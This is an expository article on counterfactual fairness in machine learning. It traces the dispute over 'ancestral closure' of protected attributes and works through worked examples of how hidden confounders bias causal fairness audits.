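# Ancestral Closure and Unobserved Confounding in Counterfactual Fairness Analysis

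## Causal graphs, counterfactuals and counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging predictions about people, such as a forecast that a borrower will default or that a defendant will reoffend. A predictor meets the criterion if each person would have received the same prediction had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different, with everything the attribute affects changing accordingly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the criterion as a guide to building fair machine learning systems. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which a decision must not discriminate. People decide which characteristics count before the analysis begins, and that decision is a value judgement.

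Fairness through unawareness, by contrast, requires only that the predictor leave the protected attribute out of its inputs, and demographic parity requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that leaving out race achieves little when a home address predicts it fairly accurately. Demographic parity does not distinguish between the several ways a gap between groups can arise, which people judge quite differently. Counterfactual fairness handles both problems by modeling explicitly what causes what. But it cannot be checked from data alone. Checking it also requires causal assumptions, including assumptions about what causes the protected attribute itself, and the dispute about "ancestral closure" arose over these assumptions.

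A denotes the protected attribute, X a person's other features, Y the outcome, and Ŷ the prediction of Y.

### Structural causal models and their graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable under study, in which the right-hand side determines the left. Kusner and colleagues define it as a triple (U, V, F). V contains the observed variables. U contains the background variables, unobserved factors that nothing in V causes and that account for differences between individuals. F contains one function for each observed variable:

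Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ among the observed variables, and Uᵢ for the background variables that enter its equation. A probability distribution over U, together with the equations, determines a distribution over V. Each person corresponds to one setting of U, and given that setting, the equations determine the value of every variable in V for that person.

A causal graph shows which variables enter which equations. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no cycles. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard family-tree terms. In the graph A → X → Y, A is a parent of X and an ancestor of Y, while X and Y are descendants of A. By convention, a variable is also a descendant of itself. The non-descendants of A are the variables that A does not affect, including A's own causes.

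University admissions make a good first example. In data from Berkeley in the 1970s, men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to gain admission. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, give a small model that produces exactly this gap. Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, let D be 1 for applicants to science departments and 0 for applicants to arts and humanities, and let Y be 1 for admission:

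A = 1 with probability 0.5

D = 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.2A

Y = 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.7D

The randomness in these equations comes from background variables. For example, U_D is a random number between 0 and 1, and D, the choice of department, equals 1 when U_D falls below 0.5 + 0.2A. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments, which in this invented university accept 80% of applicants, while other departments accept 10%. The admission rates are therefore 45% for women and 59% for men. Gender does not appear in the third equation, so the whole gap comes from the choice of department. A different model, with a direct effect of gender on admission, could produce the same 14-point gap, and a reader who saw only the gap could not tell which model produced it.

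A graph contains much less information than the equations. The arrow A → D allows an effect of any size, including none. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules the effect out. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that an analyst's assumptions therefore lie in the missing arrows.

By default, each variable has its own background factors, independent of all the others. If one unobserved factor enters the equations of two variables, say A and X, the analyst draws a two-headed arrow, A ↔ X. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, define this symbol as shorthand for A ← U → X, where U is unobserved. Such a factor is called a hidden common cause, or unobserved confounder, and is denoted H below. It makes A and X vary together, although neither affects the other through it. Plečko and Bareinboim draw two-headed arrows between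 race and age and between race and sex in their graph for COMPAS, a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. An analyst who draws no such arrow between two variables assumes that they have no unobserved common cause.

### Computing a counterfactual

To work out what would happen if A took some value, the analyst replaces A's equation with that value and leaves every other equation alone. This is an intervention, and it differs from observing that A has the value. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, since people water more in dry months, but a farmer who switches it on for ten minutes does not.

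A counterfactual about a particular person uses what the analyst has observed about that person and then changes one thing. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives the procedure in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

Suppose X = 2A + U, where X is a test score in arbitrary units, and a person has A = 1 and X = 5. Abduction infers the person's background variables from the evidence. Here, 5 = 2 × 1 + U, so U = 3. Action replaces the equation that produced A with A = 0. Prediction computes X from the remaining equation with the same U, which gives X = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. If this person's A had been 0, the score would have been 3 instead of 5. Pearl describes the three steps in terms of time, as explaining the past, changing the course of history as little as possible, and predicting what follows.

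Comparing this person with someone else who has A = 0 and the same score of 5 does not test counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues show in their supplement. The other person has U = 5, so the two have different backgrounds and only happen to share the same X. A predictor can treat them differently and still be counterfactually fair to both.

Often the evidence does not determine U. Suppose the records show only whether a person reached a pass mark of 4, and that before seeing any records the analyst considers U equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If a person with A = 1 passed, their score 2 + U was at least 4, so U is 2, 3 or 4 with probability one third each. With A set to 0, the score equals U, and the person passes only if U = 4. The probability that they would have passed is therefore one third. Because counterfactual outcomes can be uncertain in this way, the fairness criterion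 compares their distributions.

The counterfactual score also depends on the equation. If the equation were X = A + U, the person who scored 5 would have U = 4 and a counterfactual score of 4.

### The definition

Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive with A set to a. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x and every value a of the protected attribute,

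P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take. (Kusner and colleagues write the background variables into the formula as well; Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, confirms that the shorter notation is equivalent. He is one of the four people who devised the criterion.)

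Both sides condition on the same evidence about the actual person. The left side is the distribution of the prediction the person in fact receives. The right side is the distribution after inferring U from x and a, changing A to a′, and recomputing. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) puts this in everyday terms, saying that "we would not make a different prediction for this person" had the attribute been different, given what we know about them.

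For the person with A = 1 and X = 5, the predictor Ŷ = X gives 5 in the actual world and 3 in the counterfactual one, so it fails the test. The predictor Ŷ = X − 2A gives 5 − 2 = 3 in the actual world and 3 − 0 = 3 in the counterfactual one. It passes even though A appears in its formula, because subtracting 2A removes what A contributed to X and leaves U.

Kusner and colleagues' opening example has the same structure. An insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes both accidents and a preference for red cars, X. Members of one racial group like red cars more but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, X = 2A + U and Y = γU, where A is race and γ is a fixed number. An insurer who predicts accidents from car colour alone charges that group more. An insurer who fits a regression on both colour and race gets the prediction γX − 2γA = γU, which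 is fair. Including race therefore prevents the harm that unawareness causes in this example, but it does not always do so. If race also affected the accident rate directly, so that Y = γU + ηA, the same regression would reproduce the ηA term in its predictions, and they would not be counterfactually fair.

Counterfactual fairness constrains each individual's prediction, not the average. A rule that strongly favours half the population and strongly disfavours the other half because of A could have no average effect and still violate the criterion. The criterion does not require accuracy; as Silva notes, a coin flip is counterfactually fair. In its basic form, the definition counts every route by which A affects the prediction, so in the Berkeley model an admissions forecast that used the applicant's department would fail, even if one regards the choice of department as free. Kusner and colleagues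 sketch a path-specific version for people who consider some routes acceptable.

### A sufficient condition

The simplest way to ensure that a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair is to make it a function of only the non-descendants of A (Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper).

To prove this, suppose Ŷ = g(W), where W is a set of variables, none of which descends from A. For any setting u of the background variables, the value of W after an intervention on A depends only on the equations for W and its ancestors. A is not among these variables, so the intervention does not change any of these equations. W, and therefore g(W), has the same value under A = a and A = a′. Both sides of the definition weight each u by its probability given X = x and A = a, so the two distributions of Ŷ are equal, as the definition requires.

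The condition is sufficient but not necessary. X − 2A is a function of two variables that both count as descendants of A, but it is still counterfactually fair because the dependence on A cancels. Such cancellation holds only if the equation is correct, whereas applying the lemma requires only knowing which variables A affects.

Background variables are also non-descendants, since nothing in the model causes them, so a designer who can infer U may use it in the predictor. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption. At level 1, the predictor uses only observed non-descendants of A. At level 2, the designer postulates an unobserved trait that causes several features and infers its probable value for each person. At level 3, the designer writes full equations, such as X = 2A + U, and uses the leftover term U in the predictor. Each successive level extracts more information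 from the data but requires more assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

### The law school example

The standard illustration uses records of American law students from a study by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC, 1998), which followed the class that started in fall 1991. LSAC undertook the study after rumours of very low bar passage rates among examinees of colour had led potential applicants to doubt whether a legal education was worth the time and money. Kusner and colleagues use data on 21,790 students from 163 schools. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes a slightly smaller version, with 20,798 students, and lists two customary tasks for it: predicting who passes the bar exam and predicting first-year grades.

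The 2017 paper addresses the second task. A school knows an applicant's race, sex, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and LSAT score, and wants to predict their first-year average grade (FYA). The paper assumes that social factors bias GPA, LSAT and FYA, so its assumed graph has arrows from the protected attributes, race and sex, to all three.

This leaves no observed features to use at level 1, since they all descend from race and sex. At level 2 the researchers postulate an unobserved variable K, called knowledge, with arrows to GPA, LSAT and FYA. They assume K is independent of race and sex, estimate its probable value for each student from the other variables, and predict FYA from K alone. At level 3 they regress GPA and LSAT on race and sex and keep the residuals, the part of each score that race and sex do not account for. They then predict FYA from these residuals, which play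 the same role as U = 3 above.

| Predictor | Inputs | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | race, sex, GPA, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (level 2) | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (level 3) | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a predictor's errors. The level 2 predictor's RMSE is about 6% larger than that of the predictor with access to everything, which is a modest loss of accuracy.

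Kusner and colleagues then test the two ordinary predictors. They fit the level 2 model to the data, use it to generate students with their actual race and sex and again with a different race or sex, and compare the predicted grades. Changing race shifts the Full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the Unaware model's. Changing sex makes almost no difference to either because the fitted model's weights are similar for men and women. Its weights on GPA are 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and its weights on LSAT are 1.1 for both.

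These findings are about simulated students generated by the researchers' own model. The paper is open about this, since it aims to show how the method behaves when the assumed model is correct. The graph has no arrows pointing into race or sex and no two-headed arrows touching them. This encodes an assumption that is easy to overlook, that nothing that shapes a student's race separately affects the student's grades.

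### Building a predictor and auditing one

The discussion so far has taken the perspective of the designer, who chooses the inputs and can always restrict them to variables that A does not affect. The algorithm in the 2017 paper takes this approach. For each person in the training data, it draws plausible values of U given x and a, then trains the predictor on those values and any observed non-descendants of A.

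An auditor, by contrast, has to assess a predictor that already exists and probably uses descendants of A. The auditor needs to determine whether its outputs would have changed had A been different. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) describes a tax authority that scores people for fraud. Bob is a local resident with an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier puts his probability of fraud at 0.2. The auditor assumes that income equals 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob's U is then 0.2, and as an immigrant he would have earned 0.7. The auditor runs the classifier on an immigrant with an income of 0.7 and checks whether the fraud score stays close to 0.2. If the true effect of nationality on income is not 0.2, then 0.7 is the wrong income to test.

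Auditing is harder when the auditor cannot run the system. Rho and colleagues study COMPAS from its recorded scores, so the score is another variable whose equation is unknown. They report the difference between the two sides of the definition, with zero meaning fair, and emphasise that the data and graph together often do not determine a unique value for this difference. By contrast, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses no causal model. Its method neutralises the features that stand in for a protected attribute and records whether the hiring decision changes. This requires only the ability to query the system, but it addresses the narrower question of whether the scorer's use of those features altered the decision.

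Silva objects to treating counterfactual fairness as an all-purpose diagnostic. He writes that judging an existing outcome was "a task which we did not aim at". He is responding to an example by Plečko and Bareinboim in which A is gender, X is performance and Y is salary, with X = −A + U₁ and Y = A + X + U₂. Substituting for X gives Y = U₁ + U₂. Salary does not change with gender, so it passes the test, even though employees with A = 1 receive a premium that exactly offsets their lower performance. Plečko and Bareinboim consider this a defect in the criterion. Silva answers that the example contains no predictor, and that a designer who dislikes basing predictions on U₁ should have declared the path through performance acceptable at the outset. His reply is a fair defence of the criterion's original purpose, but it does not help an auditor who has only the salaries, because a pass may conceal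 two effects that cancel.

The 2017 supplement mentions the probability of sufficiency, which is better suited to existing decisions. This is the chance that the decision would have been different, given A, X and the decision actually made. An auditor can use the decision as evidence about a person, but a designer cannot because it has not been made yet. Most audits nevertheless use the 2017 definition or a close variant.

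The causes of A matter to both designers and auditors because, under Lemma 1, a predictor can use them, and because a cause that A shares with X or Y creates an association that is not an effect of A. In a linear example from Loftus and colleagues, Z affects both A and Y, and A also affects Y. If all coefficients and background variances are 1, people one unit apart in A differ by 1.5 units in Y on average, although raising A by one unit would raise Y by only 1.

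## Three meanings of "ancestral closure"

The phrase comes from a four-sentence paragraph in the 2017 paper. Kusner and colleagues placed it directly after the lemma that lets a designer use any non-descendant of A, because the lemma has an awkward consequence. A's causes are non-descendants, so a predictor may use them freely.

Kusner and colleagues accept this. They argue that if it seems counterintuitive, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, not the definition, and that "typically we should expect set A to be closed under ancestral relationships" in the causal graph. A is a set because a designer may protect several attributes, such as race and sex. A closed set contains every ancestor of each of its members. Their one example is that a designer who protects race should also protect mother's race, which helps to determine a person's own race.

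This consequence might trouble a reader, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let R be a person's race and M their mother's race, each coded 0 or 1, with only R protected. Half of the mothers belong to each group, and 95% of children have the same race as their mother. The predictor Ŷ = M equals 1 for 95% of people with R = 1 and 5% of people with R = 0, a gap of 90 percentage points. A predictor equal to R would have a gap of 100. Yet Ŷ is counterfactually fair, because a child's race does not affect the mother's, so changing R leaves M and the prediction unchanged. A lender could therefore pass the test while turning away one group almost as effectively as if it used the applicants' own race, by asking for their mother's race instead.

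### Three claims under one name

Later authors have used "ancestral closure" for at least three different claims:

- **A value judgement.** Anyone who protects A should protect the causes of A as well.
- **A no-shared-cause assumption.** Nothing affects both A and another variable, except by way of A.
- **A measurement requirement.** The dataset records all of A's ancestors.

None of the three claims implies another. Suppose that A affects X and has a single cause, C, so the graph contains C → A → X. The graph may also contain C → X, people may decide to protect C, and the dataset may include C, in any combination. In each row of the table, exactly one of the claims holds.

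| Graph | Protected set includes C | A and X share no cause | Dataset includes C | Example (C, A, X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A → X and C → X | yes | no | no | mother's race, race, wealth |
| C → A → X | no | yes | no | draft lottery number, veteran status, earnings |
| C → A → X and C → X | no | no | yes | region of birth, religion, income |

In the first row, a country's law protects mother's race, but loan files omit it. Mother's race affects a person's wealth both through the person's own race and through inheritance. In the second row, a lottery decides who serves in the army and affects earnings only through service. The law protects veterans but doesn't cover lottery numbers, which nobody kept. In the third row, the file lists each person's region of birth, which affects both religion and income, and the law protects only religion.

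The value judgement and the no-shared-cause assumption are connected in one way, which probably explains much of the confusion. Once C joins the protected set, the set {C, A} has no cause outside itself, so as a whole it shares no cause with X, although A on its own still does. If an analyst could add every ancestor, known and unknown, nothing would confound the resulting set. But the protected attributes in the 2017 paper are observed variables, so a hidden common cause cannot be added. In the graph A ↔ X, A has no observed ancestors, so the set {A} is already closed, yet A and X are still confounded.

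### How later authors read the paragraph

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, define a closed set of protected attributes as one with "no observable cause or unobserved cause that is shared with another variable". They say that counterfactual fairness explicitly requires this no-shared-cause assumption and that most causal graphs in the fairness literature satisfy it, and they adopt it throughout their paper.

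They adopt it in order to show how much follows from it. Suppose that nothing affects both A and X, and that all background variables are independent of one another. The features a person would have if A were set to a are then

X(a) = f(a, U_X)

and U_X is independent of A. So X(a) has the same distribution in every group. This property is called ignorability, and it is what an experimenter obtains by assigning a treatment at random. For the law school data it means that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would on average have looked just like those of the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe, since some of those men, born female, might never have considered law at all.

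If C affects X directly, the equation becomes X(a) = f(a, C, U_X). C also affects A, so its distribution differs between the groups and ignorability generally fails. Deciding that C deserves protection does not change this equation, yet Fawkes and colleagues justify requiring closure by that value judgement. They explain that without closure, a predictor could discriminate based on causes of the protected attribute, such as mother's race. This reason supports a different claim from the one in their definition.

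Plečko and Bareinboim read closure as a requirement on the data. They say the protected attributes, their parents and all further ancestors "should be measured and included in the set of endogenous variables", meaning the variables V that the model's equations determine. They call this very stringent and hard to ascertain in practice. They then quote the 2017 paragraph from the remark about where the fault lies, omitting its two opening sentences, in which Kusner and colleagues permit a predictor to use a protected attribute's parent that is not itself protected.

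Plečko and Bareinboim kept this account when they revised their technical report in February 2023, changing only small points of grammar. Their 2024 monograph also analyses counterfactual fairness.

They define closure as a measurement requirement but then criticize it as if it were an assumption about hidden common causes. They contrast it with two-headed arrows, which stand for such causes, and object that assuming there are none is a strong assumption. It is a strong assumption, but recording all of A's ancestors changes only what an analyst can calculate, not whether shared causes exist. In the religion example, region of birth still affects both religion and income even though it is in the file.

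Part of Plečko and Bareinboim's complaint holds despite the confusion. They object that counterfactual fairness does not account for spurious effects, the part of a group disparity that runs through causes shared by A and the outcome. For example, the predictor equal to mother's race satisfies the criterion even though it produces a 90-point gap, none of which is an effect of the child's own race. But they go too far in writing that the criterion rules out such variation "by construction". The definition still applies in a model with shared causes; it just doesn't count their contribution against the predictor.

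*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies closure to cases where the designer does not know the causal graph and has to learn it from data. The learning algorithms examine which variables are independent of each other, and they often find that two variables are linked without being able to tell which affects the other. Some variables then remain only possible descendants of A. A cautious designer can leave all of these out, but the predictor is then less accurate. In simulated graphs with 30 variables, the cautious predictor had an average error (RMSE) of 1.02, against 0.85 for one built with knowledge of the true graph.

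Zuo and colleagues avoid the problem with an assumption drawn from the closure paragraph. They reason that if religion is protected and place of origin affects religion, then place of origin should be protected too. They conclude that in most cases A will be a root node, a variable with no arrows pointing into it, and they assume this from then on.

This assumption turns every undirected link at A into an arrow out of A, which lets the method orient other links too. Suppose the method now has A → X, and the data link X to Z but not A to Z directly. If Z affected X, then A and Z would be two separate causes of X, which would leave a recognisable pattern of dependence in the data. If the algorithm did not find that pattern, X must affect Z. By repeating this reasoning, the method sorts every variable into definite descendants and definite non-descendants of A. The designer can then choose inputs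 exactly as if they knew the true graph.

Zuo and colleagues apply this method to the mathematics grades of 395 secondary school students, with sex as the protected attribute. They infer that sex affects four of the other variables: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out, and study time. A predictor that uses only the remaining variables has an RMSE of 3.51, compared with 3.49 for one that uses everything, including sex. Its measured unfairness is necessarily zero, because they use the same learned graph to choose its inputs and to test its fairness.

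For sex in this dataset, the root-node assumption is easy to defend, because nothing else in the file, such as study time, could have caused a student's sex. But closure does not imply that each protected attribute is a root. If religion and place of origin are both protected, the pair has no outside cause, but place of origin still affects religion. An analyst who protects religion alone and treats it as a root reverses that arrow, so that religion affects where a person comes from.

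The mistake does little harm to a designer here, because the method discards place of origin as a supposed effect of religion, and someone who accepted closure would have discarded it anyway. It does more harm to an auditor, who would calculate from the same graph that a person of another religion would have been born somewhere else, and would then test the system on the wrong counterfactual applicant. The assumption also does not rule out hidden common causes, so Zuo and colleagues assume separately that there are none.

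### Silva's reply

Silva replied in 2024 that closure "was never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness". He addresses mainly Fawkes and colleagues, whose paper he otherwise calls excellent, and says Plečko and Bareinboim make the same mistake.

He first notes that the paragraph opens by allowing a predictor to use a parent of A that is not in A. In his view, this rules out requiring by default that such parents be protected. The advice that follows is for people who find this counterintuitive. If a modeller does not find it counterintuitive to leave some ancestor out of A, "then we just keep it out".

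More fundamentally, he argues that the protected set is an input. In 2017 he and his co-authors wrote that whether an attribute is protected "is taken as a primitive in any given problem", and he repeats that this is a value judgement which no automated procedure should make. Someone who draws the causal graph first may well reconsider the set after seeing it, but counterfactual fairness does not determine whether they should add some ancestors, variables that are not ancestors, or nothing.

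Silva also says the paragraph grew out of a discussion with reviewers at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning, where the four researchers first submitted their paper. He takes responsibility for introducing it confusingly and suspects that the formatting misled people. It appears in a section called "Implications" under the heading "Ancestral closure of protected attributes", as though closure followed from the definition. He now thinks the heading should have stated that counterfactual fairness "allows for the use of ancestors of A" in defining Ŷ. He meant closure only as an example of why one might revisit the choice of A by thinking causally.

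Silva considers it irrelevant that most published graphs imply ignorability, because those papers were introducing new concepts and kept their examples simple. Failures of ignorability are a problem for causal modelling in general, including counterfactual fairness.

Silva is right about the definition. The formula contains no condition on the causes of A, and the proof of Lemma 1 holds whatever those causes are. But his account of the paragraph is milder than the paragraph itself. In 2017 he and his colleagues expected the protected set to be closed "typically", and they wrote that mother's race *should* be in it. That is a fairly firm recommendation, though not a requirement, and a reader could understandably take it as more than an example.

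Silva is also partly arguing about something different from Fawkes and colleagues. He defines closure as the idea that every ancestor of a protected attribute must be protected by default, and he refutes that idea, but their definition concerned shared causes. The criterion does not *require* the absence of shared causes, but this does not contradict their observation that most applications assume it. Researchers made the assumption because the examples were simple, but an applied study that copies the simple graph still depends on it.

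### What the 2017 text supports

The value judgement is there in the paragraph, as an expectation with room for exceptions.

Kusner and colleagues do not state the measurement requirement, though Plečko and Bareinboim's reading has some basis in the notation. Kusner and colleagues define the observed variables as A and X together, so an ancestor can formally enter the protected set only if it is observed. A designer would therefore need data on every ancestor in the graph only if they followed the recommendation to the letter.

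The paragraph doesn't mention shared causes either. But a little further on, Kusner and colleagues discuss two fairness criteria that cannot both hold when the outcome is associated with the protected attribute. They explain the association as an effect of A on Y, explicitly assuming that nothing confounds the two, "as expected for demographic attributes". Fawkes and colleagues were therefore right to find the no-shared-cause assumption in the 2017 paper, but they attached it to the wrong passage. The assumption supports this one argument and is not part of the definition.

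The expectation also seems to conflict with the paper's own example. If mother's race affects a family's wealth, and wealth affects whether a loan is repaid, then mother's race is a common cause of race and repayment. The two passages are consistent if the protected set already includes mother's race, because the enlarged set no longer shares that cause with the outcome. Kusner and colleagues do not make this connection, and their law school model, which protects only race and sex, omits mother's race.

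### Where the chain of ancestors should stop

Treating mother's race as a protected attribute closes the loophole in the opening example. With A = {M, R}, predictions must stay the same when either or both attributes change. The predictor Ŷ = M now fails because changing M changes the prediction.

It also puts other inputs out of reach. Let W be family wealth and X a credit score, in arbitrary units:

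W = M + U_W

X = R + W + U_X

The background terms U_W and U_X are independent of both M and R. People with R = 1 score 1.9 points higher on average than people with R = 0. One point is the effect of their own race. The remaining 0.9 comes from their mothers' race through family wealth, because the average of M is 0.95 in one group and 0.05 in the other.

If only R is protected, a designer may use W, which R does not affect, and also X − R, which equals M + U_W + U_X. Predicting with X − R is counterfactually fair, but the prediction still differs by 0.9 points between the groups. If M is also protected, the designer can no longer use W by itself and has to subtract M's contribution too. This leaves X − R − M = U_W + U_X, which has the same average in both groups.

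The two protected sets fit different questions. With R alone protected, the question is what would have happened if this person had been of another race but had the same mother, home and inheritance. Protecting both means the mother's race can also change, along with all its effects on the family's circumstances. People who ask how race has disadvantaged someone often mean this broader comparison, because much of the disadvantage comes through the person's parents.

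The same reasoning applies to the grandmother. If race passes from mother to child 95% of the time in every generation, a predictor equal to grandmother's race separates the groups by 81 points, and one equal to great-grandmother's race by 73. Seven generations back, the gap is still 48 points. A set that is closed within the causal graph ends wherever the analyst stopped drawing the graph, which is a largely arbitrary place.

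The graph gives part of the answer. For a predictor computed from recorded variables, adding the race of a grandmother or earlier ancestor to {M, R} makes a difference only if the file records it or it affects something in the file by a path that avoids both M and R. If the grandmother's race mattered only through the mother's race, the chain could stop at the mother. But if a bank refused the grandmother a mortgage because of her race, and the family is poorer today as a result, there is a separate arrow from her race to W. Subtracting the contribution of M would then leave the effect of the grandmother's race through that arrow in the prediction.

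Whether a predictor should ignore those traces remains a value judgement, and for some ancestors it plainly should not. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, the insurer is supposed to base its prices on aggressive driving. Aggressive driving also causes crashes, some of which leave people disabled. If disability were protected and the protected set had to be closed, the insurer could no longer use aggressive driving, or a driver's accident record, which aggressive driving affects. Few people would call that fairer, which supports Silva's remark that protecting ancestors sometimes makes sense and sometimes does not.

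A designer therefore has to consider ancestors one at a time. The case for protecting mother's race is that people inherit the protected group membership through it, which is not true of reckless driving. Place of origin, as a cause of religion, is harder to classify. In a country where each region has its own faith, a lender that uses region of birth is close to using religion. Where faiths are mixed within every region, the lender may be using little more than information about the local economy.

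## Which causes of a protected attribute must be observed

An analyst can calculate A's effect on other variables exactly without recording most of A's ancestors. Requiring all of them would rule out almost every analysis, because the causes of a person's race or religion go back generations and no dataset contains them all. A few ancestors do make the calculation fail if they are hidden, and the causal graph shows which ones.

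### How a hidden cause distorts an effect

Suppose A is religion, coded 0 or 1, and X is 1 for people with a high income. H is region of birth, 1 for the north and 0 for the south, and half the population comes from each. In this invented country, region affects both religion and income:

A = 1 with probability 0.8 if H = 1 and 0.2 if H = 0

X = 1 with probability 0.7 if H = 1 and 0.3 if H = 0

A does not appear in the second line, so religion has no effect on income. The two religious groups nevertheless have different incomes. The regions are equally large, so 80% of people with A = 1 come from the north, compared with 20% of people with A = 0. Therefore

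P(X = 1 | A = 1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(X = 1 | A = 0) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

An analyst who ignores region and draws only A → X attributes the whole 24-point gap to religion. If a lender approves exactly the applicants with X = 1, this analyst reports a violation of counterfactual fairness, even though changing an applicant's religion would not change the lender's decision.

An analyst who has recorded region can adjust for it by comparing the two religions within each region and then averaging over the regions, weighted by population. In the north, 70% of people of each religion have high incomes, and in the south 30% do. The average is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 for both religions, so the effect of religion on income is zero.

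The same hidden cause can also conceal a real effect. Suppose employers discriminate against people with A = 1, which lowers their probability of a high income by 0.24 in both regions, to 0.46 in the north and 0.06 in the south. Then

P(X = 1 | A = 1) = 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.38

This equals the figure for people with A = 0. Without region, religion and income are not associated in the records, and collecting more records would not help. An auditor would clear a lender who relies on income, even though discrimination has cut the share of one group with high incomes from 62% to 38%.

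A linear model gives a general formula for the error. Let X = βA + γH + U, with U independent of A and H. If the analyst regresses X on A alone, the fitted slope is Cov(A, X)/Var(A), and substituting for X gives

fitted slope = β + γ Cov(A, H)/Var(A)

The second term is the bias, which is zero if H does not affect X or is uncorrelated with A. In the religion example, γ = 0.4, Cov(A, H) = 0.15 and Var(A) = 0.25, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.24, the gap calculated above. In the earlier credit score example, where mother's race affects the score through family wealth, regressing the score on the applicant's own race gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, almost twice the true effect.

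This error affects every individual counterfactual. When A changes from a to a′, a person's X changes by β(a′ − a) under the true equation, but by the fitted slope times (a′ − a) under the fitted one. The difference is γ Cov(A, H)/Var(A) per unit of change in A, and it is the same for everyone. The earlier person with A = 1 and a test score of 5 would have scored 3 with A set to 0, because β = 2. If γ = 2.5 and Cov(A, H)/Var(A) is again 0.6, the fitted slope is 3.5, and the analyst calculates a score of 1.5.

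The bias also affects predictors built from residuals, as Kusner and colleagues do at level 3. In this example the residual, ignoring constants, is X − 3.5A = 2.5H + U − 1.5A. It still depends on A, so a predictor that uses it is not counterfactually fair. Comparing group averages would not reveal the problem, because regression residuals have the same average in both groups.

### Back-door paths

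An effect is identifiable if the distribution of the observed variables and the assumed graph together determine its value. It is not identifiable if two models fit the graph and produce the same observed distribution but have different effects. The religion example provides such a pair. One model has no effect of religion on income and a strong effect of region. The other has a 24-point effect of religion and no effect of region. Both fit the graph with A → X and A ↔ X, and both produce 0.62 and 0.38. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, call this graph the bow graph and describe it as the simplest case in which a causal effect is unidentifiable.

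*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives a test for whether a set of recorded variables is enough to remove confounding. A path is any sequence of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from A to X begins with an arrow into A, as in A ← H → X. Such a path can make A and X vary together even if A does not affect X.

Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that passes through it, unless the variable is a collider, meaning that both neighbouring arrows on the path point into it, as in H₁ → C ← H₂. A collider blocks the path until the analyst holds it or one of its descendants fixed, which opens that part of the path. For example, if a college admits people for either grades or sporting talent, the two may be unrelated among applicants, but admitted students with poor grades will tend to be good at sport.

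A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if no member of Z is a descendant of A and Z blocks every back-door path from A to X. The effect is then identifiable, and the adjustment formula gives the distribution of X with A set to a:

P(X(a) = x) = Σ_z P(X = x | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z)

This is the calculation above, with region as Z.

The parents of A always satisfy the criterion if the analyst has recorded them all. Every back-door path enters A through a parent, and that parent cannot be a collider on the path because its arrow points to A. Holding all the parents fixed therefore blocks every back-door path, so more distant ancestors need not be in the data. Among people whose parent variables have the same values, A varies only because of its own background factors, much as if it had been assigned at random. Tian and Pearl (2002) state in *A General Identification Condition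 for Causal Effects* that if no two-headed arrow touches A, adjusting for A's observed parents identifies its effect on every other variable.

The table shows four positions that a hidden ancestor H can occupy. In every row, A may also affect X.

| Graph | Does the hidden H cause bias? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H → A | No | a draft lottery number that affects earnings only through military service |
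| H → C → A and C → X, with C recorded | No, after adjusting for C | grandmother's race, if it matters only through mother's race |
| H → A and H → X | Yes | region of birth, affecting religion and income |
| H → A and H → Z → X, with Z recorded | No, after adjusting for Z | mother's race, if it affects a credit score only through family wealth and the applicant's own race |

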